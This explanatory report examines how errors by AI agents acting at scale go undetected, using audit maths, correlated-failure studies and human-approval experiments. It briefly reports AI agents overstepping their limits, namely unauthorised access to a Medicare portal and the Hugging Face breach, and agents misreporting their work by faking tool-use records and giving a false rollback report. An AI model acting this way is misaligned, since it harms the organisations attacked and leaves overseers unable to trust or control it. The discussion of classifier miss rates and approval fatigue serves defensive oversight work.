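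| Duration | About 45 minutes | About 4 years and 4 months |
| Average rate | About $10 million a minute | About A$1.1 million a day |
| Time from clear warnings to the halt | Over two hours | Almost three years |

Knight lost in about seven seconds what Robodebt claimed in a day, ignoring the exchange rate. At Knight's speed, a person who notices a fault has too little time to investigate it, so the system needs an automatic limit that stops it. The people with the power to stop Robodebt had enough time to do so but did not.

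The royal commission's overview in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Tasmanian Times, 2023) describes repeated warnings. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that income averaging might not be lawful. After the scheme grew to 20,000 notices a week in September 2016, the media reported many debts that were demonstrably wrong. Members of an administrative tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove what a person had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method.

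The government paused the scheme in January 2017 and resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded that it met the legal requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. At the scheme's average rate of raising debts, the delay from the start of 2017 until it ended added more than A$1.1 billion in unlawful debts, though the actual pace varied.

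The people affected could disprove a debt only while they still had evidence. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, but the debts went back as far as five years, so many of them had lost the chance to disprove a debt before the first letter arrived.

RNZ (2025) put the total cost of Robodebt repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion, including a settlement that still needed court approval. It also reported the royal commission's finding that the scheme caused multiple suicides. Refunding the money years later could not undo those deaths.

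### AI agents discovered late in 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs, according to Bot Mutiny's unsigned blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI informed the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, by writing to a public inbox. The responsible agency told the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

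The government's systems had not detected the access either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation will examine why. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the access and almost four more to report it, and the warning then took five days to reach the country's cyber security agency. Better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened only the first of these delays. To shorten the other two, the organisations needed a rule about whom to tell and how quickly. The agency did not know about the weakness until OpenAI's email arrived, so it could not fix it sooner.

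In a similar case reported by Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had taken unauthorised actions against three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. The company therefore disclosed the earliest actions at least three months after they happened. It may have detected them sooner, so the time to disclosure is only an upper limit on the time to detection.

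Alerts are no help if nobody stops the system. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Unlike Knight's staff, who missed their warning emails, OpenAI's staff investigated the alert but misjudged it.

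### Why an AI system's errors can go unnoticed

A conventional program often stops with an error message when something goes wrong. A language model that lacks the necessary knowledge may still answer, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that such answers sound plausible. A wrong deletion looks the same in the database as a correct one. The agencies add that if an attacker misuses a trusted agent, the log shows a trusted identity performing permitted actions, which delays detection.

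Agents can also give false reports of their actions, as the Replit agent did about its rollback. In a letter to OpenAI, US Representative Greg Casar writes that investigators of the Hugging Face attack found agents faking records of their tool use, and that none of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted a person. A company that learns about errors only from its agent's reports may therefore learn about them very late.

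Errors often come to light mainly through complaints from the people affected, but complaints can take a long time to arrive, and some errors never prompt one. A customer whose record an agent has deleted may not find out until their next order. A job candidate whom an agent wrongly removes from a list will probably never know. People also have little reason to complain about errors in their favour, such as an overpayment.

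Even people who know about an error may not be able to report it. Robodebt's designers left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. The Federal Court of Australia noted that many recipients were vulnerable and ill-equipped to understand or challenge the debts.

A company can shorten the delay in several ways:

- Check the result in the affected system instead of relying on the agent's report. A script can compare each deleted record with recent payments, for instance.
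- Compare totals. The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it, which would have revealed the fault quickly.
- Keep the log where the agent cannot change it, and have several independent monitors compare it with the agent's reports, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend.
- Let unusual behaviour pause the agent automatically, so that a person has to decide whether to restart it rather than whether to stop it.
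- Give affected people a way to complain to someone who can halt the agent.

### How many actions to audit

A company can also have a person check a random sample of the agent's actions afterward. Such an audit limits how long a fault continues, though unlike approval, it can't prevent an individual error. The larger the share of actions checked, the sooner the person is likely to find a fault.

1. If the company audits a share *a* of all actions at random, each wrong action has a chance of 1 − *a* of escaping the audit.
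2. If the fault has caused *k* wrong actions, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − *a*)<sup>*k*</sup>.
3. The chance that the audit has found at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*k*</sup>.
4. For a small *a*, this chance reaches 95% after about 3/*a* wrong actions, by the same calculation as the rule of three.

The table applies the formula to a fault that causes ten wrong deletions a day, assuming a perfect auditor and a cost of $2 per check.

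| Share audited | Cost per day | Chance of finding the fault within 7 days | Time until the chance is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 | 7% | 300 days |
| 1% | $200 | 51% | 30 days |
| 5% | $1,000 | 97% | 6 days |
| 10% | $2,000 | 99.9% | 3 days |

Checking every deletion would cost 20,000 dollars a day, while auditing 5% of them would cost 1,000. Auditing 10% would double that cost but bring the 95% mark forward by only three days.

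If an auditor recognises only a share *d* of the wrong deletions, the effective sample falls from *a* to *ad*. With a catch rate of 70%, a 1% audit needs 43 days to reach a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong deletion, well outside the recovery window. The company can measure the catch rate by adding a few known errors to the sample.

The audit sample has to include some deletions chosen at random. If the auditor always checks the first 100 deletions of the morning, and a fault affects only records that the agent processes at night, the auditor will never find it. The company can check risky deletions more often, but it still needs the random checks because it may not know which deletions are risky.

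Suppose a fault of this kind begins once a year. A 1% audit costs 73,000 dollars a year and finds the fault after ten days on average. The average loss from the fault is then about 31,000 dollars, compared with 765,000 dollars if it is discovered on day 45. But about 26,000 of the 31,000 dollars comes from the one case in twenty where the audit takes longer than 30 days. An average detection delay well inside the recovery window therefore makes the risk look smaller than it is, and the company should also look at the slow cases.

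### Fitting the response into the recovery window

Detection is only the first step, because staff then have to stop the agent and repair the damage. Autonomous execution can rely on cheap repair only if

detection time + halting time + repair time < recovery window.

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, similarly requires a car to detect a fault and reach a safe state before the fault could lead to a dangerous event.

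Suppose the company stores deleted records for 30 days and needs one day to stop the deletion agent and five more to identify and restore the affected records. It then has to discover a fault within 24 days to save the oldest record. With a perfect auditor, a 1% audit has a 91% chance of finding the fault in time, and a 2% audit has a 99% chance. Keeping the 1% audit but storing deleted records for 60 days raises the chance to more than 99%. Longer storage may be cheaper than more auditing, unless the records contain personal data that the company should erase quickly.

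The company should time each step in a drill instead of assuming how long it takes. Knight's staff noticed their problem almost immediately but took about 45 minutes to stop the orders, and the Australian government took almost three years to stop Robodebt after its flaws became public. The company can stop the agent sooner if it decides in advance which findings require a halt and who may restart it.

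If the three steps fit into the window, the company can assume that each error costs 50 dollars, and reviewing every deletion is not worthwhile. If they don't fit, it has to assume 5,000 dollars, as though nobody could restore the records, and a good enough reviewer is worth the money. Letting the agent delete records on its own is then no longer justified, even though it makes no more mistakes than before.

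When an agent leaks a secret, the disclosure cannot be undone, however quickly it is detected. Fast detection can prevent a second disclosure, but preventing the first requires a control that works before the action is executed.

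## What changes when the same system acts many thousands of times?

At high volume, even rare errors become likely. If an agent carries out *N* actions and each is wrong with probability *p*, the company should expect *Np* errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If the deletion agent averaged ten wrong deletions a day, it would have an error-free day about once every 60 years.

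The company can also divide the total number of errors it will tolerate by *N* to get the maximum acceptable error rate. If it accepts 100 wrong deletions a year out of 3.65 million, the agent may be wrong at most once in 36,500 deletions. The table gives the limits for an error so serious that the company accepts only a 1% chance of it per year.

| Actions per year | Chance of at least one error if *p* is 1 in a million | Highest *p* that keeps the chance at 1% |
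|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 3,650,000 | 97% | about 1 in 365 million |

By the rule of three, showing that the agent meets the last limit would take about 1.1 billion error-free trials, or 300 years of its normal work. Shu and Wei apply the same formula to irreversible losses and warn that organisations often mistake a low error rate per action for a low overall risk.

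### Comparing the agent with people

Suppose a clerk deletes 200 records a day and gets 1 in 500 wrong. The agent deletes 50 times as many records at half the error rate, so it makes 25 times as many errors. The fair comparison is with the 50 clerks needed for the same work. Together they would make 20 errors a day, so replacing them with the agent would cut the total to 10.

This comparison assumes that the company would otherwise have hired 50 clerks. If it would have kept one clerk and left most obsolete records alone, the agent adds 9,800 deletions a day. When staff can't restore the records, each added deletion has an expected loss of 5 dollars, which is probably more than the storage it frees is worth.

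An AI agent's errors may be more dangerous than those of 50 clerks, even if it makes fewer of them. Fifty copies of the agent can easily all misread the same field on the same morning, which 50 clerks will rarely do.

### The same average with a much worse day

Correlated errors occur together across many actions because they share a cause. Suppose the deletion agent makes no errors on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the other day a shared fault makes all 10,000 deletions wrong. The average is still ten wrong deletions a day.

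| | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong deletions per day | 10 | 10 |
| Most days | 4 to 17 | 0 |
| Worst day in 1,000 | about 21 | 10,000 |
| Cost of the worst day if staff can't restore anything | about $105,000 | $50 million |
| Chance of a year without any errors | practically 0 | 69% |

The approval rule uses only the average loss per deletion, *pL*, so it doesn't distinguish between losing 50,000 dollars a day and losing 50 million at once if the averages are equal. A company that could easily pay the daily losses may not survive the single large one.

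Most real cases lie between these extremes. Let *r* be the average correlation between the errors of two deletions, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The standard deviation of the daily total, a measure of how far it usually strays from its average, is

√(*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)).

If errors are independent, the standard deviation of the number of wrong deletions is about 3. A correlation of 0.01 between errors raises it to about 32, and a shared fault that makes all the deletions right or wrong together raises it to 316. For *N* deletions with correlation *r*, the relative variation is the same as for *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent deletions, so at a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 deletions are equivalent to about 99 independent ones.

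Copies of one AI system share a model and often the same instructions, tools and data, so a flaw in any of these can cause errors in many copies. EngX, an online community of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, calls repetition the predictable weakness of automation, because one wrong decision applied to 5,000 support tickets becomes an incident. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

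### Do separate systems make different mistakes?

A company could try to avoid shared faults by using several systems. Engineers had the same hope for N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system uses the majority result. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran each version on a million random cases.

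The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same geometry mistake, forgetting that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as 0.

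Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. They found 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many agents drew a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in different programming languages.

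Different language models also often give the same wrong answer to a question. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one test, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so they would have matched a third of the time by chance.

Better models seem to make the problem of shared mistakes worse. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The study used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old, so it doesn't show how often current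 agents take the same wrong action.

More recent work on AI judges, models that assess other models' answers, also finds correlations between models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42 on one test, about the same as between Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a model whose weights anyone can download. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges. By the formula for independent deletions, the nine are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be equivalent to fewer than three.

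### When many institutions use one model

Different organisations may use copies of the same system, and none of them sees the whole pattern of decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If each employer ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model and the same job description, 75% would get none, because every employer would choose the same quarter.

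Some of these applicants may be unsuitable for the job, so the 20% is not an error rate. A shared model may even help applicants on average, according to earlier work by Peng and Garg cited by Kim and colleagues, because those who receive several offers can choose among them. But an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects loses access to the whole market, even though each employer sees only one rejected application and may reasonably consider the error minor.

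### How much a second AI checker adds

If a second AI system checks each deletion and misses 1 error in 20, multiplying the two error rates gives an estimate of 1 deletion in 20,000 that is both wrong and unnoticed. As with the rule that blocks deletions of customers with open contracts, this estimate holds only if the two systems fail independently.

Ghanem uses a coincident-failure ratio to test this:

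ρ = share of actions that are wrong and pass the check / (agent's error rate × checker's miss rate).

The miss rate in this formula comes from errors planted independently of the agent. A ratio of 1 means the two systems fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together.

Suppose 1% of the customer records have an ambiguous date. The agent gets one in ten of these wrong and makes no other errors, which gives the usual error rate of 1 in 1,000. The checker misses half the errors in ambiguous records and 5% of those in other records. If the company tests the checker with errors spread evenly over all records, it misses about 5.5% of them, so the company expects one wrong deletion to get through about every two days. In fact, five get through every day, about nine times as many, because all the agent's errors are in ambiguous records.

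When the same cases are hard for both the agent and the checker, more errors go unnoticed than their average rates alone would predict, even if the two systems don't communicate or copy each other. The true rate of unnoticed errors equals the agent's average error rate times the checker's average miss rate, plus the covariance between the agent's chance of making an error and the checker's chance of missing it.

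The catch rate *d* in the approval rule must therefore be measured on the agent's own errors. In this example it is 50%, although testing with planted errors gives almost 95%. The company can measure it by having people recheck a sample of the deletions that the AI checker passed.

Buying the checker from another company does not reliably make its errors independent. Ghanem notes that vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested a fact-checking system with an auditor from another model family and found its results no more independent. When the auditor was a different-sized model from the same family, its errors were more distinct. This is only one experiment, but it is a good reason to measure the ratio instead of judging independence by brand.

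### Why withdrawing a fault is not enough

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American cyber security company, sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its protection software. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to Microsoft's estimate.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but it did not repair the others. Many could no longer start normally, so they could not download a correction, and technicians had to delete the faulty file on each machine. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, which no later update could undo. The software was not an AI agent, but a provider that sent a faulty model or instruction to every copy of an agent would face the same problem. Restoring the old version would stop new errors but would not undo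 the payments, messages and deletions the agents had already completed.

### Stricter limits for larger accidents

Safety regulators can treat one large accident differently from many small ones by using a societal-risk curve, or F–N curve, which plots the number of people killed, *n*, against the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *n* people. The maximum frequency they tolerate, drawn on the same graph, falls as *n* rises. Britain's HSE, for example, considers a risk intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people has a chance of more than 1 in 5,000 per year.

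The main question is how steeply the limit on accident frequency should fall as the number of deaths rises. Under a proportional limit, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. Dutch guidance for hazardous plants is stricter. It allows accidents with at least ten deaths at most once in 100,000 years and those with at least 100 deaths at most once in 10 million years, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times as rare.

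A company can draw a similar curve for deleted records. Suppose it tolerates one fault a year that wrongly deletes 100 or more records. A proportional limit would then allow a fault that deletes 10,000 at most once in 100 years, and a limit as steep as the Dutch one would allow it at most once in 10,000 years. The shared fault occurs about every three years, so it exceeds both limits.

The steeper limit is controversial. One accident that kills a hundred people causes as many deaths as a hundred accidents that kill one person each, so money spent on preventing the large accident may save fewer lives than the same money spent on preventing the small ones. But large accidents can do more damage per victim, because they exhaust the capacity to respond.

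Errors that are cheap to reverse one at a time may be impossible to reverse when thousands occur together. Suppose 10,000 records are lost at once, and staff notice immediately but can restore only 200 a day. They can save 6,000 within the 30-day recovery window. The other 4,000 are lost for good, for a total cost of 20.3 million dollars. If the same 10,000 errors came in a hundred batches of 100, staff could restore all the records for 500,000 dollars.

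### Keeping a shared fault small

A shared fault is expensive if it goes unnoticed, but it can be cheap to find. If every deletion on a bad day is wrong, a person who checks the first five before the agent continues will almost certainly notice. Even a reviewer who catches only 70% of errors would miss all five on about one bad day in 400, provided that the same mistake doesn't fool them every time. These checks cost only 10 dollars a day. But if a fault affects only 1 deletion in 100, it takes about 300 checks to be 95% confident of finding it.

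Staged release applies the same idea to changes. A new version of the agent might handle 100 deletions on its first day, 1,000 on the second and all 10,000 on the third, with a check before each increase. The stages have to cover instructions, tools and data as well as the model. CrowdStrike let its customers delay new versions of its program, but the faulty file was a content update, which went to everyone at once. A staged release can't find a fault that appears only after the last stage, such as one triggered by a month-end file.

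Rate limits restrict how much harm a fault can do before someone stops it. If the company can tolerate losing *M* dollars and needs *T* hours to notice a fault and halt the agent, the highest safe rate is

*M*/(*LT*) actions per hour.

If the company can tolerate a loss of 500,000 dollars, each error costs 5,000 dollars and the company takes two hours to respond, the agent may delete 50 records an hour. That is 1,200 a day, or only about an eighth of the work. The company can respond faster, accept a larger loss or let the agent delete restorable records more quickly. EngX recommends tighter limits for actions that are harder to reverse, and a rehearsed "safe mode" in which the system can still draft and summarise but can't act.

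A limit on an AI system's actions must cover all its copies together. If 50 copies may each delete 200 records before an inspection, one shared fault can destroy 10,000. A 200-record limit keeps the loss to 200 only if the database enforces it across all copies.

Using different systems can help even when their errors are correlated. When Ron and colleagues combined their AI-written programs in groups of three and took the majority result, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting corrects mistakes that only one of the three programs makes, but not those that two of them share.

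Combining several AI-written programs improves reliability less than it would if their failures were independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the programs came from a single model, that share was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

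A company can require two systems to agree before it acts, instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310's wing flap controls ran two programs and disconnected if the results differed too much, and how a Swedish railway system turned the signals red if its programs disagreed. Both had a safe response to disagreement. The deletion agent has one too, since it can keep the record, but an agent that must stop a fast cyberattack may not.

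Recovery copies need the same separation. Even with separate permissions, a mirror that immediately repeats every change will also repeat all 10,000 wrong deletions, so at least one copy must lag behind. During the CrowdStrike failure, some administrators found that the keys they needed to repair encrypted computers were on servers that had crashed too. A company should therefore practise restoring thousands of records at once without using the failed system.

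### When scale makes a system safer

Scale also has advantages. If one record in a million has a property that confuses whoever processes it, a clerk who deletes 200 records a day will come across one about every 14 years, while the agent will come across one every 100 days. Once the company has found the cause, one correction fixes every copy, whereas it would have to retrain 50 clerks separately and some might forget.

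This argument is strong when errors do little harm or can be reversed, and someone finds them soon, because the company can then learn from them without serious lasting damage. If a single error could kill someone or bankrupt the company, encountering it sooner is no advantage unless it happens in a simulation or a person stops it before it does harm.

The cases also have to be sufficiently independent. With the shared fault, the company has a 69% chance of seeing 3.65 million correct deletions in a year. If it then treated the deletions as independent, the rule of three would put the error probability below about 1 in 1.2 million, when it is actually 1 in 1,000. Because the fault affects whole days, the company has only 365 independent observations. From these it can conclude that fewer than about 1 day in 120 is bad, so it could still lose 50 million dollars next week.

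A correction sent to every copy can itself fail everywhere at once. CrowdStrike's faulty file, for example, was meant to help its software detect new methods of attack. When the company finds a fault in the deletion agent, it can pause all copies immediately, since a pause is easy to reverse, and then release the correction in stages.

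## Does human approval stop the errors it is meant to stop?

The catch rates in the deletion example, from 30% to 90%, were invented. In recent experiments, people reviewing the work of AI systems stopped from about one in seven to three in four of the errors.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default in Claude Code, it also published an experiment comparing the mode's classifier with human approval. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the prompt's text had changed.

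The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people.

Anthropic sells the product that did better. The testers also weren't risking their own code, and people protecting their own work might look more closely. The announcement does not give the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocked in this experiment, which matters because any classifier can catch more harmful commands if it blocks more commands overall.

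In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if 1 deletion in 1,000 were wrong, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

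### Higher catch rates in other experiments

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day, in a session of about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action stopped these oversteps 59.6% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the action, with 30 of the 34 allowing a fairly harmless call to the airport but only seven allowing a public post that the user was travelling.

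Another group in the experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an action beyond its task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Choosing to be asked did not make them more careful, although the comparison is not fully random because the prompts people saw depended on the rules they had written.

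In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe requests with a conventional approval prompt and 76% with the best of four designs.

Physicians did worse when checking AI-drafted messages to patients. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Biro and colleagues found that they caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

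The share of bad requests may explain part of the gap. Half the requests were bad in Hossain and colleagues' experiment and 39% in Yan's, but Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. Reviewers who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking for them. The deletion reviewer would see one bad request in 1,000, which is closer to the Anthropic experiment.

### What these rates are worth

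The table applies the approval rule, using the measured rates, to deletions that staff can't restore. For these, the expected loss is 5 dollars and a review costs 2 dollars.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Loss prevented per deletion | Gain after paying for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | $0.68 | −$1.32 |
| Physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues | 25–33% | $1.25–1.67 | −$0.75 to −$0.33 |
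| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, conventional prompt | 45% | $2.25 | $0.25 |
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 59.6% | $2.98 | $0.98 |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, best design | 75.8% | $3.79 | $1.79 |
| A hypothetical good reviewer | 80% | $4.00 | $2.00 |

At 10,000 deletions a day, the company would lose $13,200 by hiring reviewers like Anthropic's testers and gain $20,000 by hiring the good ones. None of these experiments involved deleting customer records, so the company has to measure its own reviewers' catch rate before it can tell whether approval is worthwhile.

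### Replacing the reviewer with a classifier

A classifier costs far less than a human reviewer and doesn't get tired. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in which a fast filter flags suspicious actions and a slower check reasons about them. The post reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The 17% figure is based on only nine misses, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

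*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to clean up files, cancel jobs or restart services. The system let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%. Of the actions the classifier examined, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the permissible ones.

The three miss rates come from very different tests.

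| | August experiment | Earlier real cases | AmPermBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Dangerous commands inserted into permission prompts | Actions from employees' own sessions | Ambiguous operations requests |
| What counted as dangerous | A command that was clearly dangerous | An action that an employee refused or someone flagged later | An action on anything the user had not authorised |
| Source of the label | The study's design | People's reactions | Fixed rules, which an AI model applied |
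| Missed | 11% | 17% | 81% |

A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous to anyone, but cancelling a job looks routine, and whether it is harmful depends on who owns the job and what the user meant. AmPermBench places permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so it tests this second kind of judgement almost exclusively. Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict the 17%. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with the AI model on 44. Nobody reports how well people would do on the same requests, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, so we can't tell from the 81% whether a person would do better than the classifier today.

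For the deletion agent, the choice of test matters more than the choice between a person and a classifier. A classifier that stops 89% of wrong deletions prevents a loss of $4.45 per deletion, while one that stops 19% prevents $0.95. Deleting the wrong customer looks like deleting the right one, so the 19% figure may be the better guide.

Anthropic called auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. In August the company still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Meanwhile, auto mode has become the default more widely, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

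### How many reviews a team can do

If each review takes one minute, 10,000 reviews take 167 hours, which requires 21 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. A minute is fairly generous, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 33 seconds with the best design and 16 with the conventional prompt. Even at 33 seconds per review, the work would require 12 people. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, written by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent.

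If each review does take a minute, 21 people would be too few in practice, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to teams that check AI output. The average wait before a review begins is

*U*/(1 − *U*) × (1 + *V*)/2 × *S*.

Here *U* is the share of the team's capacity in use, *S* is the average time between completed reviews when the whole team is busy, and *V* measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). With *V* = 1 and requests arriving at random, a team of 21 people is busy 99.2% of the time and the long-run average wait is about six minutes. With 22 people the average wait is 49 seconds, and with 25 it is 12 seconds. A few long investigations raise *V* and lengthen the wait for other requests.

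This wait is the cost *w* in the full approval condition. It also gives reviewers a reason to check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer looks closely at an item only if its perceived risk of error exceeds

θ/(κ*K*),

where θ is the cost of occupying the reviewer's time, κ is how quickly checking reduces the risk, and *K* is the cost of an error that gets through. As the queue grows, θ rises because every extra minute delays all the requests behind it. In one of their illustrations, risky items become more common, the queue gets longer, and the threshold for a close look rises from a risk of about 11% to about 33%. The reviewers in this model are neither lazy nor biased. They respond sensibly to the queue, and more errors get through.

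Requiring human approval for more actions can let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent the reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of all actions. This result follows directly from the assumed fatigue, which Turan has not fitted to data from real people.

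### Why people approve errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Approval prompts also make refusing harder than accepting, because approving takes one click, whereas refusing may require the reviewer to find out what went wrong and give the agent new instructions.

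The bias is stronger in some people than in others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public. The experiment did not cover the opposite error, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning.

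A separate problem is that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, which psychologists have known since the 1940s. If 21 people share the deletion reviews, each checks about 476 deletions a day and sees a wrong one roughly every two days. Because the agent is right in nearly every case they check, they learn to expect it to be right. Ghanem cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found such complacency in both experts and novices and reported that training did little to prevent it.

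Approval fatigue means that people get so used to prompts that they stop reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider it a core vulnerability, and that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it deliberately. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. Some of these users have therefore moved from approving actions to watching the agent. This is a different form of oversight, and it comes too late to stop an action that takes a second and can't be undone.

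The prompts themselves are often at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files. (A few cases involved both.)

### Conditions for a useful review

A reviewer must be able to do the task unaided. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others. A reviewer's confidence and visible effort are therefore no substitute for measuring the share of defects they catch. Reviewers who only approve an agent's work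 can also lose the ability to do it themselves, so Ghanem recommends regular practice without the agent.

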